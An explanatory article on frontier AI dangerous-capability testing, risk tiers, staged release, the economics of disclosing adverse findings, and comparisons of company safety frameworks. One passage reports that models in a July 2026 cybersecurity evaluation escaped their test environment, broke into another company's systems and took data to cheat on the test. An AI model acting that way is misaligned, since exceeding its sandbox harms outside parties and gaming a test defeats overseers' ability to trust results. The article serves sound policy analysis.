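# Disclosure of dangerous-capability test results and tiered release of frontier AI models

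## What is tested, what a risk tier is, and how release is limited

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Leading developers run dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing one. These test whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers of an electricity grid. A bad result can lead the developer to add protections, give fewer users access or hold the model back. The developer usually also publishes some account of the tests. Companies set most of these rules themselves, though a few governments have begun to turn parts of them into law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

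### From threat model to publication

Testing starts from a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of attacker could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a dangerous capability as one that materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The risk therefore depends on who uses the model. A model may explain uranium enrichment to anyone who asks, but it cannot supply centrifuges, so the explanation is far more useful to a state with a nuclear industry than to a lone novice.

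Testers use the threat model to decide which abilities to measure. They then compare the evaluation results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has said in advance would require stronger protections. An adverse finding is a result showing that the model has reached the threshold, or that testers can no longer rule this out. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A precautionary trigger is a rule that requires stronger protections in such a case, without proof that the model has reached the threshold.

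An adverse finding moves the model into a higher risk tier, a named class with a set of required protections, or safeguards. Anthropic's tiers include ASL-3 and OpenAI's include "High", but the companies set their thresholds at different points. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, scanning requests and answers with classifiers, and monitoring accounts. Other safeguards protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation non-profit METR, compares the twelve company frameworks published at the time. All twelve covered safeguards against misuse, and eleven covered security of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for stopping a release, and eight gave conditions for stopping development.

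The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes common practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Most companies keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model. A designated decision-maker decides whether to release the model and formally accepts any remaining risk, so a test score does not stop a release by itself. The steps also don't always follow the order described above. Companies test during training as well as at the end, and when early results look harmless, some let trusted partners use the model while in-house tests continue.

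The last step is publication, mainly through a system card, also called a model card, in which the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards when it publishes the model. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they give a reasoned assessment of the combined risk from all their models, including unreleased ones.

### The main domains

METR found that the three most common threat models in company frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Several frameworks also include loss of control.

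In biology and chemistry, the main worry is that a model will supply knowledge. It can explain a laboratory procedure and help work out why an experiment failed, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Cyberattacks have no such physical barrier because they take place entirely on computers that a model can use directly. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

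Automated AI research is a more indirect danger. If models do the work of expert researchers, new capabilities may arrive faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence up to December 2025, concluded that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident was far from a permanent loss of control, but the evaluation itself caused harm.

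### How the tests work

Question sets are the cheapest tests. Software gives the model hundreds of questions on a subject such as virology and scores the answers, often against those of human experts. Developers can finish these tests within days, which makes them useful for spotting a jump in capability from one model to the next. High scores are only weak evidence that a model could contribute to real harm, because knowing an answer is only part of carrying out an attack. Once most models score near the top, a question set also no longer distinguishes between them.

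In agent tasks, testers give the model a computer, tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden string of text on a protected machine (a "capture the flag" exercise) or getting through a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute uses one such network that takes 32 steps to complete, so testers can record how far a model gets even if it never finishes.

The most direct method is a trial that compares people working with the model and people working without it. The difference between the groups is the model's "uplift". CSIS reports two biology trials with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% in the other group.) The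 other trial put 153 participants in a laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. Writing a good protocol evidently does not guarantee success in the laboratory. The null result needs care because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, a larger trial might reveal an effect that noise has hidden. These trials are so expensive that developers cannot run one for every model.

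### Why one model can both pass and fail

The verdict on a model can depend on how much effort testers make to bring out its full ability through prompts, tools and training (elicitation), and on whether they measure it without its safeguards (pre-mitigation) or with them (post-mitigation).

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and sets the capability threshold at 60 solved. With basic elicitation, the model gets one attempt at each task and a small budget of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. With full elicitation, it gets ten times as many tokens, several attempts and better tools. When switched on, the safeguards block 90 of the 100 tasks.

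| Tasks solved out of 100 | Basic elicitation | Full elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mitigation | 48 | 63 |
| Post-mitigation | 5 | 6 |

Only one of the four scores crosses the threshold, though all four are valid measurements of the same model. The 6 measures what an ordinary user could get out of it. The 63 measures what someone could get by stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Evaluators need the 63 to learn whether the model has a dangerous capability, and many developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for this kind of testing. To learn whether the safeguards work, evaluators need both scores and evidence about how hard the safeguards are to break.

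Now suppose the model had solved 55 of the 100 tasks under full elicitation. If those tasks are a sample of all the hacking tasks that matter, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 65%, which includes the threshold. A rule that requires proof that the model has crossed the threshold would keep it in the lower tier, while a precautionary rule would move it up.

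The gaps in the invented table are realistic in size. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to twelve frontier models on seven benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute. Raising the token budget from one million to ten million added about 12 points on a set of hard mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely between models. Larger budgets added almost nothing on a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models can do. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a test on general assistant tasks, changing the scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Opus model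 by 3 points on the easiest level and 28 on a harder one. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### The ladder of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For a model with an adverse finding, five steps matter most.

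| Step | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Yes |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer picks | Yes, by ending their access |
| Vetted users | Applicants who pass a check | Yes, account by account |
| General access with safeguards | The public, through an app or programming interface | Yes for future use; answers already given stay out |
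| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own machines | No |

The second and third steps are forms of restricted release. On every step but the last, the developer can keep the model on servers it controls, an arrangement known as structured access. This lets it monitor for misuse, tighten a classifier quickly or cut off a customer. A model can also be on two steps at once. Under a trusted access scheme, vetted users such as security researchers get a version with fewer safeguards than the public one.

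Once a model's weights can be downloaded, users can remove its safeguards, run it without monitoring and share it with others, and the developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for developers to test for the worst case before such a release, including deliberate retraining for harm.

The other steps can be reversed only to a limited extent. A developer that gives partners the weights cannot fully monitor where copies go. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by hosting it, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Withdrawing a model also helps only if there is time to notice the damage. The Frontier Model Forum says reversible deployment suits risks that grow gradually but does little against sudden, severe harm. Keeping a model internal does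 not remove the danger either, since thieves can target an unreleased model and the models in the July 2026 incident were in an internal test. Solaiman also stresses that restricting release leaves power over the technology, and the ability to study it, with a few large companies.

### Who learns of an adverse finding, and what they learn

A developer can disclose test results to the public, a government or affected partners, and each needs different information. The public learns mostly from the system card. Governments can receive details that would be unsafe to publish, and some now have a right to part of them. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Affected partners are those who would suffer the harm or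 could prevent it, such as a software maker whose product the model can break into. They need to know early and in enough detail to fix the flaw.

A developer can also choose whether to disclose a test's result, its method, the decision that followed, or some combination of these. In the invented case above, the result is that the model solved 63 tasks against a threshold of 60. The method is the low-refusal version, the larger budget and the repeated attempts. The decision might be to move the model into a higher tier and admit only vetted users. Without the method, outsiders cannot interpret the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, says a capability claim of that kind "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". If a developer announces only the decision ("we have added safeguards as a precaution"), outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to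 the threshold.

The method is often the hardest of these to publish in full, because a detailed biological test can guide attackers. CSIS recommends disclosing enough for an audit while leaving out instructions that would enable misuse. Outside testers could in principle check the rest in private, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often get limited access and information, and little time.

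### History

Staged release of a language model became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The company had trained four versions and released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, four research organisations studied misuse, detection and bias under agreements with the company, and OpenAI's staff watched online forums for signs of abuse.

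They found people discussing misuse but little sign of anyone carrying it out, and they acknowledged that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. Meanwhile, one student replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing, and another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable. It had restricted the release and given partners access, but it had set no capability threshold. It acted on a general worry and relaxed the restrictions as evidence came in. Each release was irreversible because users could download the weights.

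In February 2022, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed the system card as a way to explain products that combine several models, since a model card covers only one. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card explaining how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. OpenAI then used the name for safety reports, first for its image generator DALL·E 2 and then in March 2023 for GPT-4, whose card it appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For the GPT-4 card, experts tested an early version of the model and versions with mitigations still in development, an early form of the distinction between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results.

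Two months later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide how to train, deploy and secure their models. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied such tests to tiers of protection. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

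## When companies publish bad news: theory and laboratory experiments

A safety framework does not by itself give a developer a reason to publish an unfavorable test result. Economists have studied such disclosure choices since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. Their best-known conclusion is that a seller may publish bad news even when no law requires it, because buyers would assume something worse if the seller said nothing.

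### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of the argument separately in 1981. To apply it to AI, suppose a test gives every model a safety score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), all scores are equally likely, and customers pay more for a safer model. Each developer knows its model's score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie.

Customers might first assume that a silent developer has an average model, with a score of 0.5. Every developer with a higher score then publishes, because customers are undervaluing its model. Once customers realise that only scores below 0.5 are missing, they lower their estimate for silent developers to 0.25, the average of the missing scores. Developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing, so the estimate falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has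 no reason to publish. Customers end up correctly treating silence as the worst possible news.

This argument applies to the AI industry only if several conditions hold at once. The developer must have a result, and the audience must know that it has one. Publishing must cost nothing. The audience must be able to check the result, prefer good results to bad ones, and follow the reasoning to its end. If all of this were true, a missing system card would be as informative as a terrible one, and a disclosure law would add nothing.

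Developers' safety claims are already hard to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of AI companies, warns that without them, careful developers bear the cost of safety work while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost. A good test score is then weak evidence of safety, so a developer gains less by publishing it.

Unravelling also requires an audience that responds to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that it can be incomplete when the audience's choices are discrete. Suppose a customer pays a fixed price for any model with an expected score above 0.4. If every developer stays silent, the expected score is 0.5 and the customer buys from all of them, so none has a reason to publish. Risk tiers are similarly coarse, so a developer may gain nothing by publishing a score that leaves its model in the same tier.

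### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale, and that developers with scores below some threshold t stay silent. Customers then value a silent developer's model at t/2, the average of the scores from 0 to t. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

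t − 0.1 = t/2, so t = 0.2.

If the cost of publishing is one tenth of the scale, companies withhold the worst fifth of the results. This group is larger than the cost alone would suggest because the better models in it raise customers' estimate of the worst ones.

Disclosure costs don't always stop unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible as long as no firm would end up worse off, after the cost, than if it had revealed the worst news for free. For example, if publishing cost a tenth of a developer's score, a developer with a score of 0.05 would keep 0.045 by publishing and get 0 by staying silent. In AI, by contrast, the most dangerous findings probably cost the most to publish.

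Some of these drawbacks arise even when a developer reports privately to a government. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, says companies worry that recipients will leak trade secrets or damaging results. A company whose model can infer classified nuclear information might face criminal penalties, although the legal questions are new. Publishing results also risks teaching attackers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the first edition of the research agenda, says there is a shared interest in some research on assessing dangerous capabilities but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous ones may be sensitive.

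Legal advice can also leave developers with less to disclose. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because internal documents can later be used against the company in court.

### When nobody knows whether the developer has a result

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. An earnings forecast, for example, moves the share price but gives nothing valuable away. Dye's explanation is that investors are unsure whether the manager has any information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) describes the opposite assumption, that buyers know when a seller is withholding something, as a key part of the unravelling result.

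In the AI example, suppose a developer has a test result with probability p. Otherwise it has none and cannot prove that. Publishing is free. A developer with a result publishes it if the score is higher than customers' estimate of the score of a developer that publishes nothing, so the threshold t equals that estimate.

Customers calculate the estimate by averaging over everyone who is silent. Developers without a result make up a share 1 − p of all developers and have an average score of 1/2. Developers hiding a result make up a share pt and have an average score of t/2. The threshold must therefore satisfy:

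t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The total share of silent developers, (1 − p) + pt, simplifies to √(1 − p).

| Probability that a developer has a result (p) | Scores below this stay hidden (t) | Developers that are silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
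| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A duty to test raises p, so it increases disclosure even if the law doesn't require publication. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the share of results that developers withhold from 41% to 9%, but those 9% are the worst results, which matter most if the concern is catastrophe. To cut the share to 1%, customers would have to be about 99.99% sure that the developer has a result.

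Making the test itself visible may be easier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how external evaluators could work inside developers, describes a contract that lets the developer block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. In Dye's terms, outsiders would then know that a result exists and could draw conclusions if it went unpublished. The study also describes an arrangement in which the public does not learn that the assessment happened, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developer is withholding a result or has none.

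Publishing the date doesn't help much if outsiders can't tell how many tests the developer ran. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) studies a similar problem with hedge funds. Investors don't know how long a fund traded privately before it opened to them, so the fund can drop its bad early returns and present the rest as its complete record. A developer that tested a model with several prompts and tool setups could likewise report only the setups that produced reassuring scores.

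### The incentive not to test

If a law required developers to publish every result they have, they may choose not to test. In the uniform example, suppose customers believe that an untested model has an average score of 0.5. Under a duty to publish, a developer that tests also expects an average score of 0.5, so the test is worth nothing to it. Under voluntary disclosure with p = 0.5, a developer that tests can publish a good score or stay silent and receive 0.41. Its expected payoff is about 0.59, compared with 0.41 if it doesn't test, so it would pay up to 0.17 for the test.

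*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Fewer firms test under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, although testing keeps some value because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price. Mandatory disclosure is clearly better for information that firms already hold, but voluntary disclosure can be better if the additional testing turns up enough good news to outweigh the bad news that firms suppress.

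Economic research does not settle which effect is larger. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result assumes sellers and buyers know equally little before the investigation. When sellers already know more, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome. AI developers are in this position because, before they start formal tests, they already know how large the training run was and how the previous model scored.

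That private knowledge may also put pressure on firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have their own suspicions about a product, consumers will infer from a decision not to test that its risk is above average. This pressure depends on consumers caring about the risk. In their model the buyer suffers the harm, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted pandemic or power cut would mostly be people who had never bought access to the AI. Customers therefore have less reason to punish a developer for silence about such risks than for silence about, say, the AI's reliability.

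Liability could in principle replace the missing pressure from customers. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result if firms must compensate everyone their products harm, however careful the firms were, because buyers no longer need to worry about the risk. But no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the equivalence is doubtful for the risks that dangerous-capability evaluations address.

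A more promising approach is to regulate testing and disclosure together. Polinsky and Shavell say that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that it can. They cite American product rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with only a 150-pound rider and mattresses against a flame for only 30 minutes. An equivalent AI law would require a test without specifying the elicitation. In the invented hacking example above, a developer could comply using basic elicitation, report 48 tasks solved and never learn about the 63.

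A duty to publish may matter less if outsiders can see exactly which test a firm runs. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) reports that Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showed that disclosure requirements never change the set of possible outcomes in this setting, provided the firm can prove its results. Even a well-written law needs enforcement, since firms weigh the penalty for silence against the cost of compliance, as Dye assumes in his model in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (2013).

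### What people do in the laboratory

The unravelling argument also assumes that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests this with a game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses and senders earn more when the guess is high, so in theory every sender with a number above 1 shows it.

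Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. This was sensible because many receivers guessed too high when senders disclosed nothing. Senders' predictions of these guesses were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be sceptical if they regularly find out what senders withheld.

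Unravelling can stop at the start if customers trust silent developers too much. In the original example, where every developer has a score, suppose customers always value a silent developer at 0.5. The half of developers scoring below 0.5 then stay silent. Their true average is 0.25, but customers never lower their estimate. The public gets little feedback that might correct such a mistake, because withheld AI test results may never come out.

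Other experiments have reproduced the basic pattern. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, summarise earlier work on disclosure of a single quality as showing that senders frequently withhold bad news and receivers remain too optimistic about it. In a later experiment, receivers remained naive even when they could consult one another, and also in a more realistic setting. Senders were partly to blame there, since those with middling results would have earned more by disclosing more often. In a related experiment, competition between senders increased disclosure but did not make receivers better at interpreting silence.

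Unravelling led to virtually full disclosure when Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, let participants decide in sequence and made disclosure cheap. Both changes reduced the number of reasoning steps participants had to carry out on their own. AI developers do release models in sequence, so each can see what its rivals have published, but disclosing dangerous findings is much less likely to be cheap.

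*When Public Signals Backfire* reports an experiment in which receivers also saw a public signal related to the sender's information. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers guessed higher when senders stayed silent. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. By analogy, a developer with a strong safety record might find it easier to leave out an awkward result. But these experiments are games with small stakes and simple numbers, and professional investors or government specialists may be harder to fool.

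### When danger is also an advertisement

In the cases discussed so far, the audience has preferred good news. An adverse finding about an AI model is more ambiguous, because the ability to find serious flaws in software makes a model dangerous but is also something security teams would pay for. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to around 40 organisations for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) discussed what a model "too dangerous to release" meant for the company's expected share listing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*).

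The critic Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointing out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning and that the company released the model with added safeguards two months later. The timing fits the marketing explanation but doesn't show that the warning caused the jump. Within days of the announcement, Fortune put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $30 billion, so investors had other reasons to value the company highly.

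If customers do reward dangerous capabilities, the theory predicts that developers should be fairly willing to publish a high pre-mitigation score, especially alongside a claim that the safeguards work. They should be less willing to publish a finding that outsiders can easily break those safeguards, because it would not attract customers. A system card full of alarming capability results is therefore weak evidence that its developer would also publish a safeguard failure.

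Competition, however, discourages disclosure. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of danger and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders fix the affected systems. But because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, a rival can also infer from the warning that the laboratory is probably ahead, and may speed up its own research in response. In the model, advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often than others with the same evidence.

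In Ding's numerical example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival gains by accelerating if it believes there is more than a 60% chance that a warning comes from one. Laboratories get a private benefit of 4 units from reporting and face reporting costs of between 0 and 12 units. Only 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. Because advanced laboratories publish less often, exactly 60% of warnings come from them. This leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and not, and it accelerates after 61% of warnings.

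Larger rewards for reporting lead laboratories to publish more warnings but can make an accident more likely. When the benefit rises to 7 units, 33% of advanced laboratories and 50% of the others publish, and the rival accelerates every time. Warnings then increase the probability of an accident by 0.077 percentage points, whereas they reduced it by 0.024 points at the lower benefit. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so their size is not evidence about real accident risk.

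The model's result is more reassuring when the laboratory's only reason to report is to reduce a shared accident risk. Voluntary warnings then reduce risk on balance, because a laboratory that accepts the cost of verification and the loss from a faster rival must expect its warning to prevent more harm than it causes. Ding notes that publicity can break this guarantee by giving the laboratory another reason to report. Altman's accusation therefore matters for safety as well as for Anthropic's reputation, because if warnings also sell models, a company's willingness to issue them no longer shows that they do more good than harm.

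It is unclear how strongly rivals react in practice. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. However, OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Real warnings also tend to include benchmark scores, which Ding deliberately leaves out of the model, so rivals often have direct evidence of progress in addition to the warning itself.

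Ding finds that adding a confidential channel to defenders changes the example considerably, even if it reaches fewer of them. At the lower benefit, the rival responds to about 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. Reporting rises to 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. In this model the rival never sees the confidential reports, but *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that real developers fear leaks. In 2024 the US government also had no clear office to receive such reports.

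Public warnings also reach attackers, who can study a software maker's announcement of a flaw and target users who have not yet installed the update. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of AI release decisions, argues that this objection to disclosure weakens as AI makes the search for flaws nearly free, because attackers will find them anyway. Defenders' remaining advantage is access to the newest model before attackers have it, which favours restricting release over keeping flaws secret. The argument applies poorly to biology, where a published method may help an attacker and no software update can remove the weakness.

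Finally, a warning benefits rivals, which can learn from published tests and safeguard failures without paying for the research. Ding finds that a laboratory with little of its own at stake in an accident issues too few warnings because it ignores other people's losses. In that case, a modest subsidy can reduce risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two competing firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they cannot see each other's capabilities. In Ding's model, by contrast, a rival speeds up after learning that it may be behind. Publishing an adverse finding could therefore provoke a race or help prevent one, depending on whether the companies have any prospect of mutual restraint.

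## The written rules that turn a test result into a higher tier

If a company waits for a bad test result before deciding how to respond, it will make that decision with a product nearly ready to sell. Companies write safety frameworks to make the decision earlier, but the frameworks vary widely in how much they settle in advance.

### Five frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. For the other companies, this section uses the wording in force in December 2025, when METR compared the frameworks. Biological weapons are the easiest domain to compare.

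| Company | Threshold | Compared with | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2: replacing the scarce experts needed for novel ones | For CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | CB-1: keep up ASL-3 protections. CB-2: extend them to more uses |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one | The tools available in 2021 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
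| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | A world without generative AI | Approve a safety case before general release |
| Meta | Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario | What attackers could do without the model | Stop development if the risk cannot be mitigated |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of dangerous requests | Nothing | Get below the limit before release |

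Whether a threshold changes over time depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model doesn't change its threshold. Meta considers whether its model gives attackers unique help. Once a rival's model offers the same help, the same test score may place Meta's model in a lower tier.

xAI's threshold is a post-mitigation one, based on how often the model answers dangerous requests, so a very capable model passes as long as it refuses. xAI also describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". Anthropic has a different gap. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for cyberattack, but version 3.4 has none, so Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability without a written rule that ties the result to a tier.

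The companies differ most on automated AI research. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or looks set to, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective scale grows 9-fold, and a doubled year would bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. OpenAI's High threshold is much easier to reach. It requires only that the model help OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

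In all of these frameworks, the company itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the risk assessment and any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

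OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The board can reverse that decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body is responsible for approval. No outsider has a veto at any of the three companies.

OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where necessary, and Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months. The companies promise governments much less. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic protections. Version 3.4 of the policy omits this promise, although Anthropic would send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding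 to threats if a model reached CB-2. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate document.

### Who bears the burden of doubt

Amazon promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, according to METR. This rule requires positive proof. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was precautionary and required the developer to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

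The choice of rule also affects how thoroughly a company wants to test. A developer that tests poorly under a rule of positive proof saves the cost of the tests and probably of the safeguards too. Under a precautionary trigger, it has to pay for the safeguards, because a poor test can't rule out the danger. This counteracts some of the incentive not to test that Polinsky and Shavell describe, but only if someone checks whether the tests were good enough.

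The drawback of a precautionary trigger is that almost every new model may end up in the higher tier. Anthropic (2026) reported, when explaining why it rewrote its policy in February 2026, that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

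Version 3.4 combines the approaches. Anthropic still acts on doubt about known biological weapons. For automated research, it considers the threshold met if it determines that one of the conditions holds, so doubt generally favours the lower tier. (Automation need only be a plausible cause of faster progress, but Anthropic must first observe or expect the doubling.)

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A precautionary trigger would treat that unresolved doubt as an adverse finding, whereas Anthropic's rule allows the company to disagree with its reviewer and keep the models in their current tier.

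### The Claude Opus 5.5 determination

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) placed it at CB-1, but below CB-2 and the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help a novice make a known weapon, although it did not find that the model definitely could. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable as earlier models that it had conservatively treated the same way. It therefore applied the matching safeguards, including real-time classifiers. This is an example of the precautionary trigger, with the doubt about earlier models carried over to a new one.

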